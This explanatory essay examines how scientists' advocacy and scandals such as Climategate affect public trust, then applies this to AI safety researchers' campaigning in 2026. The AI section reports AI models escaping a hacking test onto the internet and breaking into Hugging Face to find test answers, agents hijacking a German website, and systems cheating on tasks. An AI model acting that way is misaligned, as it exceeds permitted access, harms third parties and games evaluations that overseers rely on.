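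The economy is the most obvious alternative explanation. US unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10% a little over a year later, and people who fear for their jobs tend to worry less about other things. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite an analysis by the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, who found that concern for the environment fell more where unemployment was high. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal compared American and European polls in 2012 and thought the recession was the main cause.

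Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins gave more weight to politicians. They combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a single measure of concern about climate change and compared it with possible influences. Statements and votes by political leaders had the strongest effect. The economy and the amount of media coverage also mattered, but extreme weather had no detectable effect. The timing is consistent with this, since Republicans in Congress were fighting a climate bill in 2009.

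December 2009 was unusually cold and snowy in much of the United States, which may have affected the second survey. But Gallup had already found a decline in spring 2009, and that November was one of the country's warmest on record.

Nobody has worked out exactly how much of the decline the emails caused, but the survey gives a rough upper limit. About 12% of adults said the story had made them more certain that global warming was *not* happening, compared with a 14-point fall in belief. Many of those people must already have been doubters in 2008, so the emails can have changed only some of their minds. Together with Pew's figures, this suggests that Climategate was a minor cause of the fall.

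The emails may account for more of the fall in trust. Two polling organizations asked an identical question about trust in what scientists say about the environment, two weeks apart in late 2009, and the second found trust 11 points lower. Neither the recession nor the parties changed enough in two weeks to explain that drop. But different organizations' methods can produce different results even on the same day. Trust in several other institutions and leaders also fell between 2008 and 2010, so general discontent may explain part of the fall in trust in scientists.

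### Did the effect last?

By May 2011, according to Leiserowitz and his colleagues, 64% of Americans believed that global warming was happening and 76% trusted scientists as a source of information about it. In September 2012 their surveys found that belief in warming had risen to 70%, almost back to its 2008 level. Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012) reports an Associated Press poll from that December in which 78% thought temperatures were rising. That belief had increased most among people who did not trust what scientists said about the environment. They apparently came to believe in warming without coming to trust scientists, so a recovery in belief is weak evidence of a recovery in trust.

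*Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014), written for Princeton University, describes how William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to study the question. They found that searches for "climategate" halved about every six days and had fallen to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Searches for "global warming hoax", which they used as a sign of skepticism, rose when the story broke but were lower in the following year than in the year before. Anderegg said it was "just not true" that the affair had permanently damaged public trust.

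Search data can't support such a strong claim. People who search for "global warming hoax" may believe in the hoax, or they may want to read a rebuttal. Hope (2014), in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism*, quotes the paper as stating that the data give no insight into changes of opinion. Goldsmith also told Hope that people should be very careful about inferring why anyone searches. That warning was sounder than his remark, in a statement from the University of Oxford, that the results suggested "no long-term change in the level of climate change scepticism".

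Maibach, whose surveys did not show Americans losing interest in climate change, also objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming?* noted that the method came from a British study and might not suit Americans. The searches are better evidence about attention, which did not decline uniformly. Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, compared searches with skeptic blogs and found that interest in Climategate grew on the blogs while it fell among the public. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) quotes him as writing that the public had "astutely lost interest", but people also stop searching when they have made up their minds.

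British polls also show a sharp drop followed by a recovery. Populus interviewed 1,001 adults for the BBC in early February 2010. A quarter did not think global warming was happening, up from 15% in November, and the share who considered it an established fact that humans were largely responsible fell from 41% to 26%. In those three months, people in Britain heard about the emails and the IPCC's mistake on Himalayan glaciers and lived through the coldest winter in about thirty years, and the poll can't separate the effects of these events.

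Researchers at Cardiff University surveyed 1,822 people in Britain between January and March 2010. They found that 78% thought the climate was changing, down from 91% in 2005, but many things could have caused a drop over five years. An ICM poll for *The Guardian* in January 2011 suggested a quick recovery, with 83% calling climate change a current or imminent threat, compared with 85% in August 2009. After severe floods in early 2014, the Cardiff group found 88% believed the climate was changing. None of these questions measured trust in scientists directly.

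### A climate scientist on Facebook

Surveys taken after a scandal can't isolate its effect, because other things change at the same time. Researchers can isolate an effect by randomly assigning people to read different things. John Kotcher, Maibach and their colleagues at George Mason University did this for advocacy in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017).

In the summer of 2014, participants in the experiment read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans.

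The post came in six versions, which Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes as levels of advocacy. In the mildest, Wilson reported a scientific finding. In others, he described the risks of climate change, discussed policy options, or urged people to act without saying how. In the two most specific versions, he recommended either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants or building more nuclear plants.

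The scientist lost credibility only in the version where he advocated building new nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not change significantly in any version. Limiting coal plants was just as specific a policy, so people seem to have minded which policy he chose more than that he chose one.

Lindsey Beall, Kotcher and others followed this up in *Controversy matters*, a study of 2,453 Americans. They varied the subject (flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather) and whether the scientist only gave information, recommended an uncontroversial solution or recommended a controversial one. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some versions and lowered it in one. Readers also judged the scientist differently depending on whether he or she seemed to want to serve the public or persuade it.

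A Facebook post by a stranger is a mild test of whether advocacy reduces trust, because participants encountered Wilson once, heard no opponent attack him and had no stake in whether he was right. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a Canadian climate scientist, welcomed the results but warned that they should not be "mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

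### *Nature* endorses a candidate

*Nature*, the journal that published Mann's hockey stick paper, endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) tested how people responded to learning of the endorsement. He recruited 4,260 Americans online in July and August 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. He left out people who supported neither Biden nor Donald Trump, which left 3,885.

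Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* as much less well informed than those who read about the redesign did, by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). Among people who read about the redesign, the gap between Trump and Biden supporters on this question was only 0.39. Trump supporters' rating of the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63. Biden supporters rated it as slightly better informed, by 0.11, and their view of its impartiality did not change significantly.

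Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus and let them pick the sources. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the redesign asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so some people turned down information that might have been useful to them.

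The damage to other scientists was much smaller. Trump supporters' ratings of American scientists in general fell by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. Their belief in human-caused climate change did not change significantly, even though the survey had just shown them a statement on the scientific consensus attributed to *Nature*. The endorsement also did not noticeably change respondents' opinions of the two candidates.

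The experiment measured how people respond when shown a scientific journal's endorsement, but many voters never hear about such endorsements. Zhang questioned people only once, so the effect could have faded within days. His sample also had too many Biden supporters, although this matters less because he reported results for each candidate's supporters separately.

*Nature* replied in an editorial that it would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded. That position is defensible, since an editor may think an election important enough to justify losing some readers' trust. But the endorsement seems to have reduced that trust without gaining the candidate any votes.

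### Why the results differ

The economists Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg studied individual scientists in *Politicized Scientists* (2024). They examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 academics and found plenty of political comment. They then showed about 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists invented academic profiles that were politically neutral or leaned left or right to varying degrees.

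People found the neutral academics most credible. The further a profile leaned in either direction, the less people believed the academic or wanted to read their work, especially if they held opposing views. So taking sides can reduce trust in individual academics as well as in journals.

| Experiment | Who took a position | On what | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | A fictional climate scientist | Climate policy | Credibility fell only when he supported nuclear power |
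| *Controversy matters* | A fictional scientist | Solutions to four different problems | Credibility rose in some versions and fell in one |
| Zhang | The journal *Nature* | A presidential election | Large loss of trust among Trump supporters |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Fictional academics on Twitter | Party politics | Neutral academics were the most credible |

The clearest difference is between supporting a policy and endorsing a candidate. Reducing emissions from coal plants is at least close to a climate scientist's subject, whereas choosing a president involves taxes, courts and many other matters on which a scientist has no special knowledge. Supporters of the other party also take an endorsement to mean that the speaker is against *them*. Donner had proposed a scale on which statements become riskier as they involve more value judgment, and Zhang thought his own results and Kotcher's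 fitted it.

Kotcher's main results are averages over all participants, which can hide a loss among one group, whereas Zhang analyzed two groups separately. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' ratings of American scientists' knowledge fell by 0.13 standard deviations. Pooling the two groups would have shown a fall of about 0.02, too small to notice.

Kotcher's experiment was also too small to detect a change of that size. It divided 1,235 people among six posts, or about 206 per post. With groups that small, chance alone often produces differences of up to 0.2 standard deviations. His finding that advocacy did not harm the wider community of climate scientists therefore rules out a large effect, but not one the size of Zhang's.

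It probably matters that *Nature* is an institution. A journal decides whose research to publish, so readers have more reason to care about its impartiality than about a single professor's. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the same statement from a scientist and from a journal.

Matthew Motta, a political scientist, surveyed the same Americans shortly before and shortly after the March for Science in April 2017. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' opinions worsened, but opinions of scientific research hardly changed. Zhang also found that people could lose trust in scientists without changing their minds about climate change.

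### What people say they want from scientists

The largest survey on the subject is somewhat encouraging for scientists who advocate. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter had no view either way on questions of this kind, so roughly half were in favor.

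Conservative and right-leaning people were less keen on scientists getting involved in policy. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did. Most countries showed no credible link between politics and trust, and in some parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. Cologna and colleagues suggested that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology. If so, the American experiments may not predict much about the effects of advocacy elsewhere.

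It is also easier to support advocacy in the abstract than to hear a scientist argue for something you dislike. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that the share of Germans surveyed who wanted political decisions to rest on science rose from 56% in September 2019, when the question was about climate protests, to 81% in April 2020, when it was about the coronavirus. But the share agreeing that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose. Many Germans apparently wanted politicians to listen to scientists but wanted the scientists to stay out of politics.

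In the 68-country survey, people rated scientists highest for competence and lowest for openness, and only 42% thought scientists paid attention to others' views. The inquiries had faulted the CRU for this same lack of openness, because it refused to answer outsiders.

### Büntgen and the myth of neutrality

Ulf Büntgen, a Cambridge scientist who works in Briffa's field of tree-ring research, wrote a short article for *npj Climate Action* in 2024. He was worried about climate scientists becoming activists, because he thought researchers should not have a prior interest in how their studies turn out, and about activists who pose as scientists. He feared that some scientists might use evidence selectively or blame too many problems on warming, and he expected this to damage the credibility of research and provoke a backlash. He did not object to scientists taking public positions.

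Christel van Eck, Lydia Messling and Katharine Hayhoe replied in the same journal that neutrality is a myth, because scientists, like everyone else, have values, and these influence which questions they study. They argued that scientists can speak up as citizens without making their research less objective, and that the evidence did not support the fear that advocacy destroys credibility.

They were right that having no values is impossible, and experiments like Kotcher's do count against a general prediction of lost credibility. But neither point answers Büntgen's main worry. A researcher can admit to having values and still leave out a tree-ring series that contradicts their argument. Readers would not notice the omission, so their trust would not show that the work was sound. Cologna and colleagues themselves caution that trust in scientists is not always warranted.

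To test his worry, researchers would have to look for errors that favor the cause in the published work of scientists who campaign and of colleagues who don't, and compare the two groups, rather than survey the public.

They also leave out scientists' peers, whose opinion many scientists care about more than the public's. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear that advocacy will damage scientists' credibility with the public from the fear that it will damage their credibility with peers. Only peers can really judge whether someone's work is objective. A scientist whose public reputation survives a campaign may still find that referees read her next paper with more suspicion.

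### Hidden advocacy that comes to light

All the advocates in these experiments were open about what they wanted. Wilson posted his recommendation on Facebook, and *Nature* printed its endorsement. Critics of the CRU, by contrast, alleged that scientists had claimed to report only the evidence while privately serving a cause. The experiments do not show how discovering such stealth advocacy affects people's trust.

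The survey by Leiserowitz and his colleagues comes closer, because it concerned private messages that had become public. But the story people heard was mostly about fraud. Among those who followed it, 69% agreed that scientists had changed their results to make global warming appear worse than it was, a charge the inquiries later rejected. So their loss of trust can't show how people would have reacted to an accurate report of hidden advocacy.

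Before showing anyone the endorsement in his experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. Stealth advocacy surprises people when it is revealed, so it might reduce trust more than the same advocacy done openly. However, Zhang did not randomly assign these expectations, and people who expected the endorsement may have differed in other ways.

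Scientists can also lose credibility by being open about their values. Kevin Elliott, Aaron McCright and others ran two experiments in 2017 about a fictional scientist who assessed the safety of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They found preliminary evidence that scientists who stated their values lost some credibility. The effect depended on whether the reader shared those values and whether the scientist had reached a conclusion that went against them. Hulme and Pielke both wanted scientists to declare their values, and the experiments suggest that a scientist who does so may lose a little credibility immediately to avoid a possibly larger loss later.

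It is also unclear whether reform repairs the damage. Tobias Wingen and colleagues showed in 2020 that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed to replicate. Telling them that psychologists had since become more transparent did not significantly restore their trust, though the experiments could have missed a small effect. The CRU published nearly all its station data in 2011, which was worth doing for the science whether or not it increased trust in the unit.

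A simple experiment could test how hidden advocacy affects trust in a scientist. All participants would read the same accurate finding by the same fictional scientist. One group would learn nothing about her politics, a second would read her own statement that she campaigns for a carbon tax, and a third would learn of the campaigning from leaked emails after she had denied any political aims. A fourth group would read leaked emails that contained only ordinary rudeness, to separate the effect of the advocacy from that of the leak. The researchers would need to report results for liberals and conservatives separately and question everyone again some months later.

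## How do AI safety researchers act as advocates, and what are they accused of?

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The best-known of them advocate openly, signing petitions, briefing politicians and publishing policy essays under their own names. Unlike the CRU scientists, many of them work for the companies that build the systems they warn about. Some critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger to win favorable rules, and others of playing it down to protect the business.

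Much of the advocacy in late 2026 refers to a July incident involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. During a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, the models exploited an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models had concluded Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

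### Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Like an IPCC assessment, it summarizes published research for governments, and more than 100 experts contribute. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article about the 2026 edition, notes that the report gives no specific policy recommendations. Bengio told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than the methods for managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He stayed within the report's rule by urging governments to act without recommending a specific policy.

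Elsewhere he has gone much further. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

Pielke would allow both roles. But an official reading the report may know which policies its chair wants and wonder whether those preferences influenced the choice of studies, and a rule against recommendations can't prevent that. Nobody has shown that Bengio slanted the report, and its many authors and government-nominated advisers would make it hard for him to do so alone.

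### A paper that ends in demands

Bengio also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which combines findings with policy. The paper examines whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors also include Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

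In the feared feedback loop, automated researchers build better AI, which supplies more and better automated researchers. But discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Economists summarize the balance between these two effects in a number called *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. The same chips can then run about 2.8 times as many automated researchers, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

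Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They warn that the estimates depend on limited data and simplified models, that evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process, and that they have no direct evidence about delays such as long training runs.

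The paper recommends that policymakers consider making companies report how far they have automated their own research, and that they prepare ways of limiting how fast capabilities grow. These recommendations are separate from the estimates of *r*, so a reader can accept the estimates and reject the limits. The call to act "urgently" is a value judgment about how much to spend on insurance against an uncertain harm, as climate scientists' support for early emission cuts was in 1996.

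Some of the evidence would bother anyone who remembers the CRU. Chan and colleagues repeat Anthropic's own estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Outsiders can't check this estimate, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want independent audits. They also claim that losing control of AI could at worst end in human extinction, citing the International AI Safety Report and a 2024 article in *Science*, both with Bengio as first author.

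### The letter from inside the companies

By one count in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed later. They included Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. In a count of 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and 267 did not give their names publicly.

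The signatories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories are well placed to know this, though it is only a fact about what the companies believe. They also saw "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, but gave no number and cited no study. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

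*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, described the open letter as a call to slow down, but the signatories had asked only for the means to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the difference was crucial. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi), he praised the organizers for writing "pacing" instead of "pause" and for not spelling out the full threat to human survival, because these choices let more people sign.

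Stephen Schneider worried in 1989 that scientists would leave out their doubts to win public support. Here the organizers sought support by leaving out the most frightening part of what many signatories believed. Some of it appeared in the personal comments on the same website, where Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to survive.

### Amodei's two essays

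Amodei, who did research on AI safety before he co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of AI agents could do against instructions.

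Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is well documented, and anyone with the companies' data could measure whether AI is advancing faster. The botnet forecast is much weaker, since he called it a worry and showed no calculation.

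The press sometimes got even the documented part wrong. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the attack as the misbehavior of an agent in a "joint project" between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the victim.

Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation in November, with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a political judgment, and knowing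 how to train AI models gives him no special authority on it.

### Hinton at the Capitol

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. On 16 September 2026 he briefed members of Congress at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Before the briefing, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named two other speakers: Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had just co-written an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

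NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), relaying NBC News, quotes Hinton as telling reporters that AI "is designing better AI" and would get out of control unless people did something. He said "We need to slow down," and when asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

The paper Hinton co-wrote that month is much more cautious. Chan and colleagues say that AI systems still cheat on some tasks and fail others without human help, and that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. Those caveats are missing from his reported remarks. He may have given them at the briefing, but it was closed and produced no minutes or sworn testimony, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

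Sanders had invited both parties, but according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity would deserve serious attention. Sanders was promoting a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Hinton's appearance probably helped him whether or not Hinton supported every clause.

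### "Fear-mongering" for profit

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written to suit itself, such as rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark about his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said harmed startups.

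Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's AI safety law for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that it had no reason to hurt startups because many were its customers. This answers the charge about small companies but doesn't rule out that Anthropic would gain an advantage over large rivals.

The essays on pacing revived the accusation. Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a stock offering, and Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's first essay as a marketing ploy before the offering, while others thought its plan was far too weak. Suspicious readers could point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leading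 companies, which Alberto identified as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Yet letting outsiders inspect a company from within is an odd way to seek an advantage, since they may find something embarrassing just before investors decide whether to buy its shares. Chan and colleagues warned of the danger of capture, in which badly written rules could let a government slow down every company except a favored one.

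The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development. He scarcely denies this, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in the Indian Express reports that he wants to limit the advanced chips China can buy and to avoid a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States.

### Funders and the bioweapons studies

Another accusation concerns funding. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through another organization. Critics said this directed policymakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms. The organization that placed the fellows replied that it did not push them toward particular policies.

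A few weeks later, 1a3orn, an anonymous writer on the web forum LessWrong, made a more specific charge. 1a3orn examined papers that policy groups were citing as reasons to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify, and argued that several had been written to support that policy. 1a3orn also pointed out that many of the papers had links to the same funder.

In one study, participants tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using an open model and a copy with its safeguards removed. The altered copy gave some of them nearly all the key information. The researchers concluded that releasing future, more capable models would help people acquire biological weapons. But they had no comparison group that used only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the model had added. In their defense, their conclusion was about future models, and they had shown how easily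 someone could remove the safeguards.

Other researchers have since run the missing comparison:

- The RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, reported in January 2024 that teams with a chatbot did not plan significantly more viable attacks than teams with only the internet.
- OpenAI tested 100 people the same month and found small improvements that were not statistically significant.
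- Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people using its newest model scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet, in a small trial of its own product.
- A randomized trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026, tested laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of those without it, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

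The criticism of the 2023 study's design was therefore right, but design flaws don't prove that anyone intended to mislead. RAND's result also counts against the idea that the foundation bought the answers it wanted. It is still uncertain whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

### The opposite charge

Some people inside the field think company researchers understate the danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out.

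*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". But OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published their findings.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology itself. In the essay Mowshowitz was responding to, Amodei had written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade it.

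Both charges could be true of the same company, even though they sound contradictory. A firm may benefit from saying that AI in general is becoming dangerously powerful, because that advertises its product, but it loses by admitting that its own model attacked someone. The best way to check a company's statements about its own incidents is to compare what it disclosed with what journalists later found. OpenAI did badly by that measure in the case of the German website.

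Working for a company doesn't always silence people. Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he warned that "Most people could die." But he was only just joining, and it would be more reassuring if he were still as blunt after some years there.

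### Should they campaign at all?

Safety researchers have argued about this among themselves at least since the 2023 pause letter. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that September, Holly Elmore called for public pressure for a pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought a pause would backfire, partly because safety researchers learn most from working with the most capable models. Amodei now says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers, but makes sense in 2026.

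The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had done theoretical safety research for years, announced in early 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication because its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time. Since the campaigning rests on this technical judgment, it is hard for outsiders to assess one without the other.

Even people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed with each other. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the rules would not sprawl. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Because the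 text is short, its more than one thousand signatures are much better evidence of shared concern than of agreement about what to do.

### Do people trust AI scientists?

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and other researchers compared public attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Their paper, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), used national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults. The scores in the table run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more favorable. The last row is liberals' overall rating minus conservatives'.

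| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Fourteen years after Climategate, Americans rated climate scientists as more trustworthy than they later rated AI scientists. But distrust of AI scientists was broad and had little to do with party. Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in attitudes to them in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists. That could change if AI safety becomes one party's cause. A briefing attended almost entirely by Democrats is a small step in that direction, but a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down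 their systems has House sponsors from both parties.

The survey questions were about "AI scientists" as a whole, so the results can't show whether people trust safety researchers more than engineers who build AI models. The survey also predates the letters, essays and hacking incidents of 2026.

In spring 2026, only 5% of Americans thought organizations representing their interests were leading AI development, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults that May and found that large majorities believed companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers.

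Yet the public largely wants what the campaigners are asking for. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public may therefore agree with company researchers' message but dislike the companies they work for.

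### Subpoenas instead of hackers

Private messages about AI have mostly come out through lawsuits. Critics used freedom of information laws against the CRU, but those laws generally don't cover private companies. A party to a lawsuit, however, can ask a court to make others hand over documents.

OpenAI subpoenaed some of its critics. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the nonprofits that opposed the change. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the nonprofit Encode, revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas from the company.

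Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded the group. Encode said Musk did not fund it. Kwon's point might justify asking about money, but it hardly explains a demand for messages to legislators about a safety bill. Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that saying so might risk his career. Nine months later, Encode helped organize *Pacing the Frontier*, which Achiam and OpenAI's chief scientist signed.

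The same lawsuit exposed OpenAI's internal correspondence. In 2024 the company published emails to counter Musk's account. In one from January 2016, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become "less open" as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". In January 2026 the court released private notes from 2017 by another founder, Greg Brockman, about whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively.

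A judge supervises this kind of disclosure, unlike the theft of emails from the CRU's server, but each side still publicizes the messages it thinks will help it win.

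## Which lessons carry over to AI safety researchers?

People have been drawing lessons for AI from climate change for several years, and the lessons contradict one another. In 2023, the writer Erik Hoel told AI safety advocates to copy what works for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants AI researchers to learn from the IPCC. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that has long fought climate regulation, presents the IPCC as an example to avoid. United Nations University (2025) makes recommendations for the UN's new scientific panel on AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, lists five mistakes of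 the climate movement.

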